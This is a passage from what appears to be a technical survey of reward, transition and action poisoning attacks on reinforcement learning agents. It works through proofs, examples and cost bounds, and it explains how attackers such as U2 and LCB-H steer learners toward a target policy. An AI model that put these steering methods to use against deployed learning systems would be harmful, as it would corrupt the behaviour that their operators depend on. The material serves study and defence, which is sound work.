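
| | Attackable: lies tapered off | Attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Robust: lies did not taper off | Robust: learner did not adopt it |
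|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The agreement is impressive for a theorem whose assumptions hold only approximately. But whether a task is labeled attackable or robust depends on how it is represented. Half-Cheetah received both labels, so a defender can't tell which applies without fixing the features that the learner will use. The experimenters also stopped the training early and tuned it by hand to get enough examples of each kind. Some of the robust representations may therefore be less finished ones, on which a learner would have trouble learning any policy, including the attacker's. Resistance to one particular attack is also weaker evidence of robustness than the proof for truly linear environments.

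A further experiment tested how precisely one has to know the environment. It used artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps, and added random noise to the test's inputs. When the margin was clearly positive or clearly negative, at least 98% of the labels stayed correct even at the highest level of noise in the reward weights. For margins between −0.1 and 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at that level. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no labels. Even small noise in the features, which the neural network has to estimate, often changed them.

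### What remains of the interval

An exact test from 2026 by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues does not settle the range between 0.05 and 0.95 that the 2020 theorems left open. When they replace the test's size constraint with the per-step limit Δ, they report a margin of 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the upper threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues. With γ = 0.9 and gaps of 1, this margin is positive exactly when Δ exceeds 0.95.

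That recovers the upper threshold at best and adds nothing about the range below that threshold. The derivation also doesn't fit the test, because it raises the target action's apparent value by Δ/(1 − γ), while the zero-cost constraint forbids any change to the target's rewards. Its intermediate inequality also gives only an upper limit on the margin, and for these numbers that limit already turns positive at 0.05.

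Zhang, Ma and colleagues let the attacker falsify the reward at every step and ask how large each change must be, whereas Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the falsification to dwindle over time. Their theorem also covers only no-regret learners, which excludes a Q-learner that keeps choosing random actions 10% of the time indefinitely. Such a learner departs from the chosen policy at a constant rate, so an attacker who has to hide the true rewards it finds must keep falsifying them at a constant rate too.

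How much the second requirement changes is easy to calculate for the three tiny environments from before. The table gives the per-step limit that a non-adaptive attacker has to exceed, first when it may falsify every reward, then when it must leave the target's rewards true:

| | Every reward open to attack | Target's rewards left true |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads that never meet | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Two actions that lead back to the same state | 0.5 | 1 |
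| Stay or leave | 0.91 | 10 |

In the last environment, staying forever has a true value of 0, so an attacker that can't inflate that value has to make a reward of 10 look negative. A per-step limit of 0.95 is enough to force the target policy in all three environments if the attacker is willing to falsify rewards forever. If it wants to stop once the learner adopts the policy, the same limit is enough only in the two road environments.

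## Proofs of what an attack costs, with and without knowledge of the environment

An attacker who leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged has to tamper only when the learner departs from that policy. Nearly every proof that an attack needs little tampering therefore proves that the learner seldom departs from the target policy.

### Counting departures

The proof for linear MDPs used one version of this argument. The learner's experience is consistent with a made-up environment where the target policy is best, so the learner's usual regret bound limits how often it departs from that policy. The same reasoning works when the attacker falsifies transitions or swaps actions.

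It rests on an identity. The expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of all the actions the learner takes, each measured from the best action in the same state. In the made-up environment, target actions have a gap of zero, and the attacker has arranged for every other action to have a gap of at least some margin m. So

number of departures ≤ regret / m

and the total falsification is at most this number times the largest change the attacker makes after a departure.

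Ignoring constants, regret of about √T and a margin of 0.1 limit departures to 10,000 in a million episodes, or 1%. Over 100 million episodes, the limit rises to 100,000 departures, which is 0.1% of episodes.

The attacker's total change to the rewards can be tiny compared with the reward the learner loses. In the three-square example, the attacker wants the learner always to go left, so it reports a reward of 2 in square 3 instead of 20. Each right move from square 1 or 2 then has a gap of 1. If the learner's regret in this made-up environment is 1,000, it makes at most 1,000 such moves. It needs two of them to reach square 3, so the attacker lowers the reward by 18 at most 500 times, for a total change of at most 9,000. The learner loses 16 in nearly every one of a million episodes, or about 16 million.

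The bound also shows how much less corruption an attacker needs to steer a faster learner. In a million episodes with a margin of 0.1, a learner with regret of T^(3/4) may depart from the target policy up to 316,000 times, and one with regret of 10 ln T only about 1,400 times. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, describes this as the learner's efficiency backfiring on it. These figures are upper limits, and a slow learner may depart less often than its bound allows.

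### An attacker who knows the environment

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, used this argument for an attacker who knows the true rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm. Their learner acts in one endless run and tries to maximise its average reward per step. They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. Their margin ε applies to whole policies, so the target policy's average reward must exceed that of every other policy by at least ε.

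The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this. Stated directly, the problem has one constraint for every rival policy, so 100 states with two actions each give 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 constraints. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state. This works because the check covers every state, including those the target policy seldom visits. In the three-square example, checking square 2 would reveal the route to the 20.

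With this simplification, the reward problem has linear constraints and standard software can solve it. It always has a solution, because the attacker may report rewards as low as it likes. If the attacker must also leave the target's rewards true, the solution is a formula. For each departure, it lowers the reward by

(average reward gained by departing + ε) / (share of time spent in that state after departing),

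or leaves it unchanged if this is negative. Suppose a departure in one state raises the average reward by 0.2 and the margin is 0.1. If the learner would spend a quarter of its time in that state, the attacker must lower the reward by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. If it would spend only 2% of its time there, the attacker must lower the reward by 15, since a lie that the learner seldom hears has to be bigger to affect the average.

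Rakhsha and colleagues simulated attacks on a chain of four states, with and without letting the attacker change the rewards for the target policy's actions. When the attacker could change them, it often needed much smaller changes to the reward function. But an online learner took those actions at nearly every step, so the attacker had to keep altering rewards at a constant rate. When the attacker altered only the rewards for other actions, the average change per step fell over time, and the total was smaller.

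Falsifying transitions, where the attacker leaves the rewards alone and changes where departures from the target policy lead, is harder. It may be impossible. If every state and action gives the same reward, for example, it makes no difference where the learner goes. In the proof that the attack can succeed, the attacker responds to each departure that needs discouraging by sending the learner towards a sink, the state with the lowest value under the target policy. This works if the learner loses enough by landing in the sink to outweigh its immediate gain from departing, with some room for the margin. The room required grows with the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy.

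In the three-square example, an attacker who wants the learner to go left can return it to square 1 after every right move. Going right then earns a reward of 1, while going left earns 2. If a right move earned 3, this attack would fail, because the learner would still do better by going right, and no square has a lower value than square 1.

The general transition problem is hard to solve exactly because it is not convex. If the attacker cannot change the target's transitions, the problem splits into one small convex problem for each departure. In the four-state chain, the reward attack worked at every margin tried, but no transition attack existed for margins above 0.85. When a solution exists, counting departures shows that the cost of both attacks grows as about √T against a learner with √T regret. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha,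 Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer follow-up, lets the attacker alter both rewards and transitions.

### Making the victims explore

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can't work out which rewards to falsify, and has no learner of its own to explore with. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents U2, an attack on a series of L learners that take turns in the same environment, such as virtual assistants that each learn independently. The attacker uses the first few learners to find out how the environment works, without trying to steer them, and then steers the rest.

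In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1. All actions now have the same average reward, but the learner doesn't know that. The learner has to try an action many times to be confident that it isn't slightly better than the others.

The proof compares the coin-flip environment with two others, one where a particular action in a particular state gives slightly more reward and one where it gives slightly less. A learner that seldom tried the action would see nearly the same data in all three environments, so it would choose the same policy in each and be wrong in at least one. A learner that reliably finds good policies must therefore try every action in every state. The guaranteed number of tries grows with the inverse square of the learner's error, so halving the error gives the attacker four times as much data.

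The attacker sees the true rewards and transitions behind the coin flips, and after each learner it works out which environments are still plausible. It stops exploring when it is sure that its changes to the rewards will exceed those of a fully informed attacker by no more than a chosen amount. It then picks false rewards that make the target policy best in every plausible environment and gives them to the remaining learners.

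*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, by Li, Zhang and Wu, calls this approach heuristic and says the moment to switch phases is hard to determine. This criticism seems unfair because U2 has an explicit stopping test and a proof that the test will be met. Li, Zhang and Wu avoid separate phases by continuously adjusting the false rewards and false next states as data arrives. Their attacker must know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is.

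U2's main weakness is its cost. The attacker falsifies every reward during exploration, so each learner used for exploration adds a cost proportional to T, the length of its run. The number of these learners grows only like log L, so the average cost per step approaches zero when there are many long-running learners. If exploration takes 50 learners, it uses 5% of a series of 1,000, but a series of 40 would end before the attack began. The theorem also requires that, with ten states and five actions, each learner find a nearly optimal policy with a probability above 99.75%.

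*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a principal can also learn the preferences of players in a game by paying them and watching how they respond. This works for any no-regret players, even if the principal doesn't know their algorithms.

### False actions and the search for the worst one

Liu and Lai's attacker can only swap the learner's actions, so it has no direct control over the rewards. Exchanging the best action and the target action whenever the learner picks either one would be pointless. The learner would come to prefer the target action, but the attacker would have to swap at nearly every step, and the learner would still earn as much as before, because the environment would receive the best action each time the learner chose the target action.

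Liu and Lai therefore leave the target action unchanged and replace every other action with the one that has the lowest Q-value under the target policy. The margin is then the smallest gap in Q-value, across all states, between the target action and the worst action. If the target action is itself the worst in some state, the margin is zero and the proof fails.

The proof requires a positive margin in every state, but some attacks can succeed without meeting that condition. In the three-square example with "always left" as the target, the attacker can turn a right move from square 2 into a left move. Going right first then earns less than always going left, so the learner gains nothing by leaving square 1. The theorem doesn't cover this example because the target action is the worst one available in square 2 with two moves remaining.

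Without knowledge of the environment, the attacker has to find the worst action by experiment. Its method, LCB-H, reverses optimistic exploration. For each action, it computes a lower confidence bound, the lowest Q-value still plausible given the data, and replaces the agent's action with the one whose bound is lowest. Either that action is bad, or the attacker learns something about its value.

To judge an action, the attacker needs to see the result of taking it and then following the target policy. A learner early in training rarely follows that policy for long, so the attacker intervenes when it departs. The attacker replaces the learner's action with the target action with probability 1 − 1/H, and with the suspected worst action with probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. It then corrects for the remaining deviations by giving more weight to episodes that followed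 the target policy. With ten-step episodes, no weight exceeds about 2.6. If the attacker used the suspected worst action half the time, weights could reach 512, and a few episodes would dominate its estimates.

The price is a smaller margin. A departure leads to the worst action only once in H times, so it looks only 1/H as bad and the learner may depart H times as often. For a learner with regret R, the bound on the number of swaps is of order

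H × R / m + SAH⁴ log(SAHT) / m²,

where m is the margin of the fully informed attack. The second term is the cost of finding the worst actions.

The theorem also requires a bound on the learner's dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode rather than with one fixed policy, as ordinary regret does. Liu and Lai need this stronger bound because the attacker keeps changing what it swaps in while it is still searching, so the environment seems to change from episode to episode. Many standard learners have no such guarantee, but Liu and Lai prove a separate result for UCB-H, a Q-learning algorithm that explores by optimism, where the number of swaps grows only like log T.

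However, the constants are so large that the guarantee gives no useful bound for Liu and Lai's own simulation. They used a ring of ten states with five actions, ten steps per episode and a billion episodes. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the margin could be at most 0.6. With the constant of 307 in their theorem, the search term alone comes to more than 11 billion swaps, but the whole run has only ten billion steps. The attack still worked well. Against all three learners tested, the number of swaps grew logarithmically and stayed close to that of an attacker who knew the environment but used the same 1/H mixture.

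Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. The learner can't be expected to hit one exact angle, so the attacker accepts any action within a chosen distance of the target. To find the worst action, the attacker splits the range of actions in half, then keeps splitting the part that seems most likely to contain it as data accumulates. The attacker may also wait before interfering, because an undisturbed learner is more likely to reach a small target range by chance. The search cost grows like T raised to some power below 1, rather than log T.

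### When rewards must stay in range

In the reward attacks described so far, the attacker can report any number as the reward. But a learner that expects ratings from one to five stars would notice a rating of minus 15. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues require all reported rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and show with a small example that this limit can make an attack fail.

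There are two states and two moves per episode. The learner can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while switching always earns 1. The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever state it starts in, and does not change the rewards for staying.

From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5. Switching and then staying earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reports 0 for the switch. No false reward within the range can remove this difference of 0.1. Swapping actions also fails, because if the attacker turns the switch into a stay, both choices earn 0.5 and the learner has no reason to prefer the target. This agrees with Liu and Lai's condition, because staying is the worst action in the first state.

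Both failures depend on the rule that the attacker never interferes with target actions. An attacker that accepted an endlessly growing total cost could report just over 0.3 for staying in the first state and 0 for switching, at a cost of a little over 0.1 for every episode that starts there. The rule is also stricter than a low total cost requires. If every episode started in the first state, the target policy would never reach the second, and the attacker could report 0 for everything there while incurring a cost only occasionally. The example is therefore an obstacle to low-cost attacks only if some episodes start in the second state.

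An attacker who can falsify both rewards and actions can use a much simpler attack. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner then moves through the states exactly as if it had followed the target policy, but gets no reward for that step. The attacker doesn't need to know or learn anything about the environment, and the attack works for any target policy whose actions have mean rewards above 0.

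In the two-state example, each departure from the target action adds at least 0.25 to the learner's regret. A learner with regret of 1,000 therefore departs at most 4,000 times, which limits the attack to 4,000 swaps. At each departure, the attack removes the reward the target action would have earned, which is exactly what the learner loses by departing. So the expected total change to the rewards equals the learner's regret, about 1,000, whatever the margin. Rangi and colleagues' bound divides the regret by the smallest target reward, but that division isn't necessary for this part of the attack's cost.

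The combined attack therefore has a cost of about √T against a learner with √T regret. A defence by Chen, Du and Jamieson shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no attack that works on every such learner can have a lower cost. Some learners can still be attacked at lower cost, as UCB-H is in Liu and Lai's work.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an attack fails even when it combines limited false rewards with occasional forced actions. In that example, however, the attacker wants the agent to take the target action only when a hidden trigger appears.

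Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards need not stay in range, an attacker can steer a single learner in an unknown environment with false rewards alone. The attacker estimates the rewards but never the transitions, and makes each departure from the target behavior look so bad that no later reward could make up for it. In the three-square example, an attacker with the map can keep the learner going left by lowering the reward for a right move from square 2 by a little over 17. An attacker without the map has to assume that a right move at the start might lead to two rewards of 20 where staying on target would lead to two rewards of 1, so it lowers the reward for that first move by more than 37, even with accurate estimates of every reward.

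This avoids U2's high-cost exploration phase, and repeating the attack on L learners has a total cost of about L√T. The proof has a gap, though, because it uses a regret bound for a fixed environment, while the false rewards change as the attacker's estimates improve. Liu and Lai handled the same difficulty by assuming low dynamic regret.

### Results since 2025

The newest theorem for an unknown environment, by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026), accompanies their test for low-cost attacks. It applies to linear MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, which may have too many states to list. The attacker knows the features but has to estimate the rest.

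The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker falsifies rewards for target actions too, until the learner mostly follows the target policy. This gives the attacker plenty of data on the policy's true rewards. In the second, the attacker penalises departures from the policy and gradually corrects for the false target rewards it gave earlier. If the first stage lasts T₁ of the T episodes, the cost bound has one term that grows like √(T × T₁) and another that shrinks like T/√T₁. The two terms balance when T₁ is about √T, which gives a total cost of order T^(3/4). For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

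The theorem assumes that both stages succeed, and it covers only optimistic learners that build a model of the environment. If either stage fails, the algorithm labels the environment non-attackable, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might still work. The theorem applies to a wider range of environments than the results for small ones do, though the attack cost grows faster.

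Two recent papers study attacks on bandits, the case with only one state. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) gives attacks that insert fake data, at a cost that grows like log T. The bound becomes very large when the target option's true reward is close to the lowest reward the attacker can fake, because the attacker then has little room to make the alternatives look worse. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) considers attacks on data logged before learning starts. It proves that in some cases every attack with a low enough cost must spend a fixed share of its effort on the target option. The rule of leaving the target alone makes sense when the attacker would have to repeat the change at every step, but a stored log only has to be changed once.

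The table compares the main results for attackers who don't know the learner's algorithm. It assumes a learner with regret of about √T, in the sense each theorem requires, and leaves out logarithmic factors except for U2.

| Attack | What it falsifies | Environment known? | Main conditions | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards, without limits | Yes | Every policy visits every state | √T |
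| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Transitions | Yes | As above, and some state is bad enough to serve as a sink | √T |
| U2, 2021 | Rewards, without limits | No | Many reliable learners in series | T log L + L√T for L learners |
| Liu and Lai, 2021 | Actions | No | Target action never the worst; low dynamic regret | √T |
| Rangi and colleagues, 2022 | Rewards between 0 and 1, and actions | No | Target actions pay more than 0 | √T |
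| Rangi and colleagues, 2022 | Rewards, without limits | No | Regret bound holds although the false rewards shift | √T |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | Continuous actions | No | Target never the worst; low dynamic regret | √T or the search cost, whichever is larger |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026 | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Features only | Linear MDP; optimistic learner; both stages succeed | T^(3/4) |

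The costs in the last column are in different units. In the three-square example, changing one right move to a left move costs 1 and hiding the reward of 20 costs 18, although either is enough to keep the learner in square 1.

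## Proofs of what no learner can guarantee

The attacks described so far succeed against learners whose regret bounds assume that the environment stays the same between episodes. Designers can also build learners for environments that an adversary changes before every episode. If the adversary can change only the rewards, such a learner does almost as well as it would in a fixed environment. But if the adversary can also change the dynamics, in some environments every algorithm keeps failing for longer than it is practical to run.

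### Changing rewards with fixed dynamics

Suppose the reward of 20 in square 3 appears in some episodes and not others, with no pattern. No learner can match a policy that knows each episode's rewards in advance. Theorists therefore compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have earned the most if followed in every episode.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced this problem in 2009. They assumed that the learner knows the dynamics, that it sees the whole reward function after each episode, and that under every policy its position soon stops depending on where it started. In 2010 Neu and colleagues gave a method for learners that see only the rewards they receive, but it required every policy to reach every state with some minimum probability. The three-square example violates this condition, because "always left" never reaches square 3. In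 2020 Jin and colleagues dropped these assumptions for a learner that doesn't know the dynamics and sees only its own rewards. Their method's regret is of order HS√(AT), which is still the best known bound. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) reaches the same bound with a method that needs less computation and updates the action probabilities in each state separately. For a learner that sees the whole reward function but doesn't know the dynamics, *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) proves a bound with a leading term of √(H³SAT).

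With fixed rewards, the best possible regret is of order H√(SAT). Arbitrary rewards therefore multiply the leading term by at most √S if the learner sees only its own rewards, and by at most √H if it sees all of them. These bounds count a state once for each step at which the learner can be there, so ten squares and ten steps give at most 100 states, and the two factors are at most 10 and about 3.2. Wei and colleagues are right that adversarial rewards make learning only slightly harder.

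The simplest learner of this kind gives every policy a weight and picks a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each episode, it multiplies each policy's weight by e^(η × reward), where the reward is what that policy would have earned in the episode and η is a small positive number. With N policies, the regret is of order H√(T ln N). There are A^(HS) policies (from here on, S again counts each state once), but ln N is only HS ln A. For the three squares, N is 512 and ln N is about 6.2.

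The learner calculates what a policy would have earned from the policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Multiplying these frequencies by the day's rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's expected total. The frequencies stay the same when the rewards change from day to day.

A learner that sees only the rewards it receives has to estimate the others. If it has a 1/400 chance of reaching square 3 in each episode, it can record 400 × 20 = 8,000 when it gets there and finds the 20, and 0 when it doesn't get there. This estimate is correct on average. The learner needs to know the probability of 1/400, which depends on the dynamics. The dynamics stay the same, so it can estimate them from all its past episodes.

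### A lock that gives no partial credit

Now suppose that a right move from square 2 leads to square 3 on dry days and back to square 1 on icy ones. "Always right" then has a different occupancy measure on dry days than on icy days. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that both the benchmark policy's frequencies and the whole set of frequencies a learner could choose from now change between episodes. The learner no longer has a stable probability to divide by, and yesterday's transitions may provide no information about today's.

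Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, built an environment that shows how bad this can get. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a version with only two rooms, numbered 1 and 2. At each step, a fresh coin flip decides which room is good and which is bad. A secret sequence of H actions stays the same in all episodes. The learner starts in the good room. If it plays the correct action in the sequence, it moves to the room that is good at the next step. If it plays a wrong one, it moves to the bad room and cannot get back to a good one in that episode. At the end of the episode, a learner in the good room has a slightly better chance of a reward than one in the bad room.

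The learner sees the room numbers but not which room is good. Because the coin flips are fair and independent, it sees a random string of 1s and 2s whatever it does. A learner that gets the first 19 actions right and the last one wrong sees the same kind of data as one that gets the first action wrong. Only the final reward carries any information, and it depends only on whether the entire sequence was correct.

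The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with A^H options, one for each sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 options. Even if the secret sequence always earned a reward and the others never did, the learner would need about 524,000 episodes on average to find it. Yet playing the secret sequence regardless of the room is a fixed policy, so the learner's regret counts everything that policy would have earned.

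If the good rooms were the same in every episode, the learner could easily solve the problem by trying all 80 combinations of room, step and action, recording where each one leads, and comparing the rewards in the two final rooms. Changing the labels between episodes makes that record useless.

Tian and colleagues prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(2^H × T) or T, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps per episode, the average regret per episode starts to shrink only after about a million episodes, and each additional step doubles that number. Schlisselberg and colleagues extend the lower bound to √(A^H × ST) and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm weights policies as before, but after each episode it updates every policy that would have taken the same actions in the states the learner saw. An episode has at most A^H different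 sequences of actions, so the regret grows with this number rather than with the much larger number of policies.

### Too little information or too much computation

Even a learner with unlimited computing power fails on the two-room lock, because it never receives the data it needs. In an earlier result, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues in 2013, the obstacle is computation. Their learner sees all the rewards and transition probabilities after each episode, so it can calculate what every policy would have earned. The weighting method then gives it regret of order √(H³ST ln A), even though the dynamics change. But with ten states, four actions and ten steps, it has to keep weights for 4¹⁰⁰ policies, a number with 61 digits.

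Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that finding a fast no-regret algorithm for this problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that task, a learner sees random strings of bits, each labeled by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in a secret set of positions, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have long assumed that no fast algorithm can learn to predict the labels.

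A small environment with changing dynamics can pose the same problem. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and each episode stands for one string. At step i, the learner either counts position i or skips it. The state flips if the learner counts a position where the string has a one. The learner earns a reward if it finishes in the state that matches the label. Counting exactly the secret positions is a fixed policy that matches every correct label, so a learner with low regret against it has in effect learned to predict the labels. Schlisselberg and colleagues state without conditions that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve no regret, but their result depends on the assumption about parity.

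They also work out the regret for each combination of what the learner sees after an episode. The table gives the factor that multiplies √T for ten states and four actions, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The benchmark is the best Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state and step. Where the table gives two numbers, the true factor lies between them.

| What the learner sees after each episode | 10 steps | 20 steps |
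|---|---|---|
| All rewards and all transition probabilities | 120 | 330 |
| Its own rewards and all transition probabilities | 200 to 740 | 570 to 2,100 |
| All rewards, but only its own transitions | 1,600 to 3,200 | 1.7 to 3.3 million |
| Only its own rewards and transitions | 3,200 | 3.3 million |

Hiding the rewards makes little difference, but hiding the transition probabilities makes the regret exponential in the length of the episode. Changing dynamics therefore make learning infeasible for a learner with unlimited computing power only if the learner also cannot find out afterwards what the dynamics were.

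The result also matters for games, because an opponent's moves help determine what happens next. In the lower bound of Tian and colleagues, the learner can't see those moves. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that seeing them doesn't guarantee low regret. The opponent in its proof has only H fixed policies and picks one at random before each episode. The learner sees every move but not which policy produced it, and its regret is still at least of order T/H or 2^H/H, whichever is smaller. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, Liu and colleagues bound the regret against Markov policies by √(H⁴S²AT), which is not exponential in H.

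### Policies with a memory

When the dynamics change between episodes, a policy that uses earlier states can outperform every Markov policy. This cannot happen in a fixed environment, where some Markov policy is always among the best. Suppose a learner passes a sign that is red or green, walks down a corridor, and then chooses between two doors. Before each episode, a coin flip determines both the sign's colour and which door leads to the reward. A policy that uses the colour can always pick the right door, but a Markov policy must choose based only on the corridor, so it picks the right door half the time. If the dynamics were fixed, the probability of finding the reward behind each door would be the same whichever sign the learner had passed.

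In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy must in general depend on the history of the episode. They give an algorithm that competes with the best such policy, with regret of order √((SA)^H × T), and prove a matching lower bound. Lykouris and colleagues had noted that reinforcement learning, unlike the bandit problem, had no effective guarantee against adversarial transitions. The new algorithm provides one, in the sense that its average regret goes to zero as T grows.

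In practice the bound is useless for all but the shortest episodes. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the factor multiplying √T is 40⁵, or about 100 million, compared with about 3,200 for the Markov benchmark. If each step earns at most 1, no learner can lose more than 10 per episode, and the bound improves on that only after about 100 trillion episodes, which would take more than 3,000 years at a thousand episodes per second. The matching lower bound means that no algorithm can have a much better guarantee.

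### A few adversarial steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues obtain much better bounds by assuming that the adversary controls the dynamics at only Λ known steps of each episode. The other transitions are unknown but fixed, and all rewards may change. They replace the occupancy measure with a conditioned occupancy measure, which separates what the policy does from what the adversary does.

In the three-square example, let only the second transition be adversarial. A condition describes one possible outcome of that transition, such as "going right from square 2 leads to square 3". Under "always right", the learner is certain to be in square 3 for its last move if this condition holds. The condition holds with probability 1 on a dry day and, say, 0.3 on an icy day. Multiplying the two numbers gives the ordinary frequency of visits to square 3, which is 1 on dry days and 0.3 on icy ones. In general,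 for episode t,

qₜ(s, a) = sum over all conditions c of μ(s, a, c) × ρₜ(c),

where q is the ordinary occupancy measure, μ is the conditioned one and ρₜ(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions in episode t agree with c. The adversary can change ρ but not μ.

The learner can therefore combine ρ with the rewards. A reward of 20 in square 3 on an icy day counts as a reward of 0.3 × 20 = 6 under the condition. This turns changing dynamics into changing rewards, which learners can handle. However, the learner has to keep track of every condition. A condition specifies a state, an action and a next state for each adversarial step, so there can be about (S²A)^Λ of them.

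If the adversarial steps come one after another, the regret against the best policy with a memory is of order

H√(S^(Λ+2) × A^(Λ+1) × T) + H²S√(AT),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T except through logarithms. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and one adversarial step, the factor multiplying √T is about 3,300, down from 100 million when every step is adversarial. The abstract of the paper gives only a leading term, which comes to 400, but that term lacks a factor of √S that appears in the theorem, and it omits the cost of learning the fixed transitions. That cost alone contributes 2,000. The bound beats the trivial loss of 10 per episode after fewer than 200,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

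The factor rises to about 10,000 with two consecutive adversarial steps and about 53,000 with three. Against Markov policies, a second algorithm reduces the factor for three steps to about 7,000, but it takes too long to run on large problems. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run a separate copy of the algorithm for every possible set of steps and learn which copy to use. With three adversarial steps out of ten, this requires 120 copies, and part of the regret then grows like T^(2/3).

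Schlisselberg and colleagues give a vulnerable router in a communication network as an example. Their model limits the adversary to certain steps, not certain states, so it fits this example only if messages always reach the router at the same step. An attacker who strikes once per episode, but at a different step each time, can make every step adversarial.

### Why corruption must cost something of order C

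If the adversary instead has a corruption budget C, regret of order C is unavoidable, as Wu, Yang and colleagues proved in 2021.

Suppose a learner chooses between two buttons, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, without knowing which is which. In the first C episodes, the attacker reports a reward of 0 for both buttons. The learner sees the same data whichever button is better, so its choices in those episodes can't depend on which one is better. If it presses the left button n times on average, it loses an average of n in reward when the right button is better and C − n when the left one is. These losses add up to C, so at least one is C/2 or more. With C = 1,000, every algorithm loses at least 500 on average in one of the two cases and can't recover that reward later.

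An attacker who sees each choice before deciding whether to lie can do more damage. Suppose one of ten buttons, chosen at random, earns 1 and the others earn 0. The attacker has a budget of C = 1,000 lies and has to lie only when the learner presses the good button. While the lies last, every button appears to earn 0, so the learner presses the good one 500 times on average in the first 5,000 episodes. The probability that it presses the good button more than 1,000 times is at most one half. If it presses it 1,000 times or fewer, the attacker has enough lies for all 5,000 episodes, and the learner wastes at least 4,000 of them. Its expected loss is therefore at least 2,000, or 2C. With A buttons, the same calculation gives a lower bound of AC/4 − C/2, which grows with both the number of actions and the budget.

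*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret for episodes with several steps. Each step in its construction has a different hidden best action, and the proof counts the regret over the first dC/2 visits to the state where the choice matters (d is the number of actions). A learner may not visit that state often enough, so the proof can't simply add up the losses from all the steps.

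Regret of order √T is unavoidable even without corruption, so no algorithm can improve on how the √T + C regret bound of Wei and colleagues depends on T and C.

### Which policy to compare with

The lower bound of order C is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues because the two results compare the learner with different policies. If an adversary corrupts every episode, C is proportional to T, so the lower bound implies that regret grows at least in proportion to T. Wang and colleagues prove that regret against their comparison policy eventually grows more slowly than T, even in this case.

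Under a corruption budget, the learner is usually compared with the best policy in the true environment, whereas Wang and colleagues compare it with the policy that does best across the environments the adversary created. Under this second benchmark, the learner with two buttons has no regret in the first C episodes, because both buttons earn 0 there, and corrupted rewards add nothing to the regret. In 2023 Jin and colleagues proved a regret bound for this benchmark of order √T plus the amount of corruption in the dynamics alone.

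The right benchmark depends on whether the changed rewards are real. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yi He, 2026) considers a learner that serves a series of users with different preferences. The rewards really do change from user to user, and the learner should be judged by each user's own rewards. But if an attacker hides the 20 in square 3 by reporting 2, the learner should still be judged by the 20. A learner that always goes left would have no regret on the reported rewards, although it loses 16 per episode. A guarantee for adversarial rewards therefore does not protect against reward poisoning, because it ensures that the learner does well on whatever rewards the attacker reports.

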